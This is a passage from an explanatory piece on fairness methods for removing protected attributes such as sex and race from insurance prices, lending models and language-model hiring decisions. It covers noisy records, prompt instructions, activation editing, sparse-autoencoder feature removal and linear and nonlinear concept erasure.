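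Lindholm and colleagues propose a method that needs less information. Their neural network receives only the permitted features and produces one price for each value of the protected characteristic, and the insurer then averages these prices with the fixed weights. The network also learns to predict the characteristic for customers who have not disclosed it. On synthetic data, this worked much better than discarding those customers' records. The method therefore still infers the protected characteristic, but it does so only during training and keeps the inference out of the price.

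Zhang and colleagues instead give the job to a trusted third party that records each customer's sex with random errors, so nobody can be sure from the record what any individual's sex is. Anyone who knows the error rate can still recover the average cost for each sex in a large group. Suppose men cost 200 on average and women cost 100, half the customers are men, and each record is correct with probability 0.8. People recorded as men then cost 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 100 = 180 on average, and people recorded as women cost 120. Dividing the recorded gap of 60 by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 gives the true gap of 100. Since the overall average is 150, the true averages must be 200 and 100.

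More privacy makes the estimates less accurate. If only 70% of the records are correct, the recorded gap is divided by 0.4, which also multiplies its chance errors by 2.5. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 5,000 customers, estimates of the two groups' costs got slightly worse when the share of correct records fell from 90% to 80%, and much worse when it fell to 70%.

When the third party doesn't know the error rate, it can estimate it from customers whose other features make their sex almost certain. Zhang and colleagues show that underestimating the share of correct records does more damage than overestimating it. On 1,338 US health insurance records, the method underestimated the share at every noise level they tested.

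### Telling a language model to ignore the attribute

A company that rents a language model can't reweight the model's predictions in this way, but it can give the model instructions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several, including one not to discriminate and one to ignore race and gender. The researchers also removed race and gender from the prompts to see how the models answered without that information.

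The instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, but they also made the models' answers less like the blind answers. Telling the models to ignore race and gender also made them answer "yes" more often overall. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that a model has ignored an attribute, because a model that accepts everybody has no gap either.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions can also stop working when the prompt changes. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real CVs from IT workers, varied the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them.

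With short, simple prompts, the warnings worked, and the four open-weight models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer with only a yes or no.

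Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's text mentions people "from all backgrounds", but deleting every phrase about diversity left gaps of similar size.

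These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in newer ones. Karvonen and Marks's results still show that a test with a simple prompt can miss a gap that appears in use.

### Moving everyone to the midpoint

The alternative is to edit the activations. Deleting the direction that separates women from men, as described earlier, puts everyone at zero along it. This can damage a network if zero is an unusual value. Suppose women average 7 along the direction and men average 5. Deletion moves everybody to 0, and the later layers may never have received such a value in training. Affine editing moves everybody to the midpoint, 6, instead:

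**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **h** is the activation, **u** is the direction with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

Karvonen and Marks applied this edit to the four open-weight models. They found directions for race and gender by comparing average activations on a separate set of synthetic prompts, after rescaling so that a few very large activations would not dominate. They made the edit at every layer and every word, so later layers are less able to rebuild the attribute from information that an edit at one layer missed.

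The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. It worked with company descriptions and hiring rules that the researchers had not used to find the directions.

The edit also worked when the models had to infer race. The researchers removed the names from the CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black, while Georgetown and Emory are mostly White and have broadly similar academic standing. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference. Models can infer more than race from a college, but the researchers had found the race direction using prompts unrelated to colleges, so the edit's success is good evidence that the models had inferred race and used it.

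The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and on the share of candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
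| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

General ability barely changed, except in Gemma-3 12B. Deleting the directions outright had left both Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The changes in acceptance rates are more worrying. Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to correcting the bias, but that doesn't easily explain Gemma-3 12B's rise of 13.5 points. Even if the model had gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, raising every group to the acceptance rate of Black women, the group it favoured most, would have raised the average by only about 12 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

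The experiment also can't show whether the edited models choose better or worse employees, because nobody knows how these candidates would have performed. MMLU only measures whether the edit harmed the model's general abilities, so it can't show whether race or gender had been helping with the hiring task.

Edits aimed at one attribute can leave others nearly unchanged. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a gender direction from a Mistral model that was making recommendations to users. The rate of gender-specific recommendations fell by 0.169, while the rate of race-specific ones changed by only 0.004. This was the study's cleanest result, and other edits may affect attributes they don't target. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

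### Removing features by hand

Affine editing requires examples that differ in the attribute. An earlier method, SHIFT, relies on human judgement instead. Marks and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, where they trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by recognising gender.

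The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find out what the classifier relied on. These are additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often tell what a feature responds to. The researchers found 67 features that mattered to the classifier, looked at the texts that activated each one, and switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to the task. Many of the 55 related to gender.

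The classifier was then tested on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
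| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Switching off individual neurons worked much less well. Even when the researchers used the gender labels to choose 55 neurons, accuracy on profession reached only 75.5%. This fits the earlier point that how an analyst divides a network into steps can change what they find.

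Removing gender made this classifier more accurate only because gender identified every nurse in the training data but didn't help predict profession in the test data. On new data like the training data, there would be no reason to expect the original classifier to do worse than the edited one.

The task was also very easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a later critique, found that switching off just ten features right after the model's input layer gave an accuracy of 85.6%. It also tested a method with no feature analysis, which deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text. That classifier was 93.7% accurate overall and 89.2% accurate for the worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. Unawareness was enough here because a handful of words carried most of the information about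 gender. The bank has no similarly small set of items to delete, because its information about sex is spread over hundreds of purchases.

Researchers have made SHIFT faster and tried it on larger models. *SAEBench* (2025) turned it into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders, using product reviews as well as biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task on three language models with a new way of finding features. Accuracy was similar to SHIFT's, and accuracy at predicting gender was close to the ideal 50%. But repeating the biography task can't address the critique, which was about the task itself.

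### How much accuracy must removal cost?

If an estimate of sex improves a model's predictions and nothing else in the data can replace it, removing it must make the predictions worse. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the estimate was unnecessary, perhaps because the model also had employment data, or the model is inferring sex another way and the removal has failed.

The first insurer's prices show how much accuracy a model can lose when the use is removed. The error in the table is the average squared difference between a customer's price and the average cost for someone of their sex. Women own the same share of family cars as men do of sports cars.

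| Share of sports cars owned by men | Error of unaware price | Saved by adding sex | Added by removing the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 80% | 1,600 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

The better a model already infers an attribute, the less it gains from being given that attribute and the more it loses if the inference is removed. A small gain from adding an attribute, such as the one Coots and colleagues found in lending, therefore does not show that removing an inference would cause only a small loss.

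Some of the best evidence that removal can leave performance nearly intact comes from medical images. Kim and colleagues removed the linear signal for sex or race from X-ray embeddings with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. But a small neural network could still recover both attributes, so the result is weak evidence about how much performance would drop if all the information were removed.

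### Linear erasure and its limits

Nora Belrose and colleagues' LEACE, published in 2023, is a standard method of linear erasure. It makes the average activation the same for women and men while changing the activations as little as possible:

**h**′ = **h** − **W**⁻¹**PW**(**h** − **m**)

Here **m** is the average activation. **W** rescales the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, **P** picks out the direction that separates women from men after rescaling, and **W**⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict sex on the data used to calculate the edit better than one that ignores the activations. This guarantee doesn't cover new data or nonlinear classifiers.

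He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this kind of erasure has an unavoidable cost when the attribute is correlated with the outcome. The bank can serve as an example. Suppose a score averages *s*₀ for applicants who repay and *s*₁ for applicants who default, and that within each of those groups men and women get the same average score. Since 10% of men and 6% of women default,

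men's average − women's average = 0.04 × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

After erasure, any linear score must have the same average for men and women, so the left side is zero. Then *s*₁ must equal *s*₀, and the score no longer separates people who default from people who repay. A useful score must therefore break the assumption and give different averages to men and women with the same repayment outcome. The bank would have made the overall averages equal by treating equally reliable men and women differently.

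He and colleagues measured how much removing a sensitive attribute harms task performance, using 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, linear classifiers were worse at detecting collapsed lungs, and an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

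Their alternative removes the difference between patients with and without tubes separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost, and within each diagnosis it hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. By design, the activations still reveal whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

This would help a bank whose network had good evidence of default apart from sex, but not the bank that has only purchase data. That bank's network can predict default only through its estimate of sex, so removing the estimate among people who repay, and among people who default, also removes all the network's information about default.

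### Erasing everything

To measure how much task performance is lost when an attribute is removed completely, researchers must also prevent nonlinear classifiers from predicting it. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train a series of small networks that each transform the activations to reduce their statistical dependence on the attribute while keeping information useful for the task. After each step, they measure how well new classifiers can predict the attribute and the task labels.

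Akbari and colleagues tested their method on biographies labelled with 28 professions, where the attribute was gender, and on tweets, where it was race. Their method reduced classifiers' accuracy at recovering gender or race to about chance, whereas the best earlier methods had left it 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

How much accuracy fell depended on the language model. With activations from BERT, a small model from 2018, removing gender noticeably reduced accuracy in identifying professions. With activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and with the profession labels available to guide the erasure, the loss was mild. The biographies were the same, so at least part of BERT's loss came from the way it mixes gender with profession in its activations. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned and not necessarily a real-world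 link between gender and profession.

The model isn't always the reason accuracy falls, though. In another experiment, they made 80% of the happy tweets African American English and 20% Standard American English, and reversed the shares for sad tweets. Race became harder to remove without losing accuracy. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating dependence from a skewed sample, but the skew also limits accuracy directly. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, 80% of the African American English tweets are happy, compared with 20% of the Standard American English tweets. A classifier whose answers are independent of dialect must label the same share of each group happy. Whatever that share is, it gets at least 30% of the tweets wrong on average, even if every tweet states its author's mood outright.

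Two other studies of nonlinear erasure also report a trade-off. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), strong erasure often required removing many dimensions of the activations, which could make them less useful. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that, on the biographies, earlier methods either lost more accuracy in predicting professions or left more information about gender than its own method did.

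Complete erasure may also be stricter than the bank needs. The discrimination-free price lets an insurer charge more for a sports car that costs more to insure, even though the price then reveals something about the owner's sex. Complete erasure would rule this out. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from removing information that the bank could legitimately use, such as employment, and not from removing the estimate of sex.

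### When removal widens a gap

Removing an inference can also hurt the group the remedy was meant to protect. In the music course described earlier, guessing students' sex from their first names partly corrected for a biased initial test and narrowed the gap between men's and women's average scores from 0.04 to about 0.015.

Suppose the school now applies the discrimination-free formula, with equal weights for men and women. Everyone who passed the initial test gets 0.5 × 0.903 + 0.5 × 0.907 = 0.905, and everyone who failed gets 0.5 × 0.136 + 0.5 × 0.050 = 0.093. First names no longer affect the score. But more men than women pass the initial test, so the gap returns to

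(0.525 − 0.475) × (0.905 − 0.093) ≈ 0.04

The formula has removed the inference about sex and left the bias of the initial test in place.

Something similar could happen in lending. Coots and colleagues' model overestimated women's risk of default when it wasn't given borrowers' race and sex. If a lender's model had partly corrected such an error by inferring sex from other features, erasing that inference would make loans more expensive for women. To check for this in advance, the lender would have to compare predicted and actual default rates for women and men, before and after the edit, which again requires knowing borrowers' sex.
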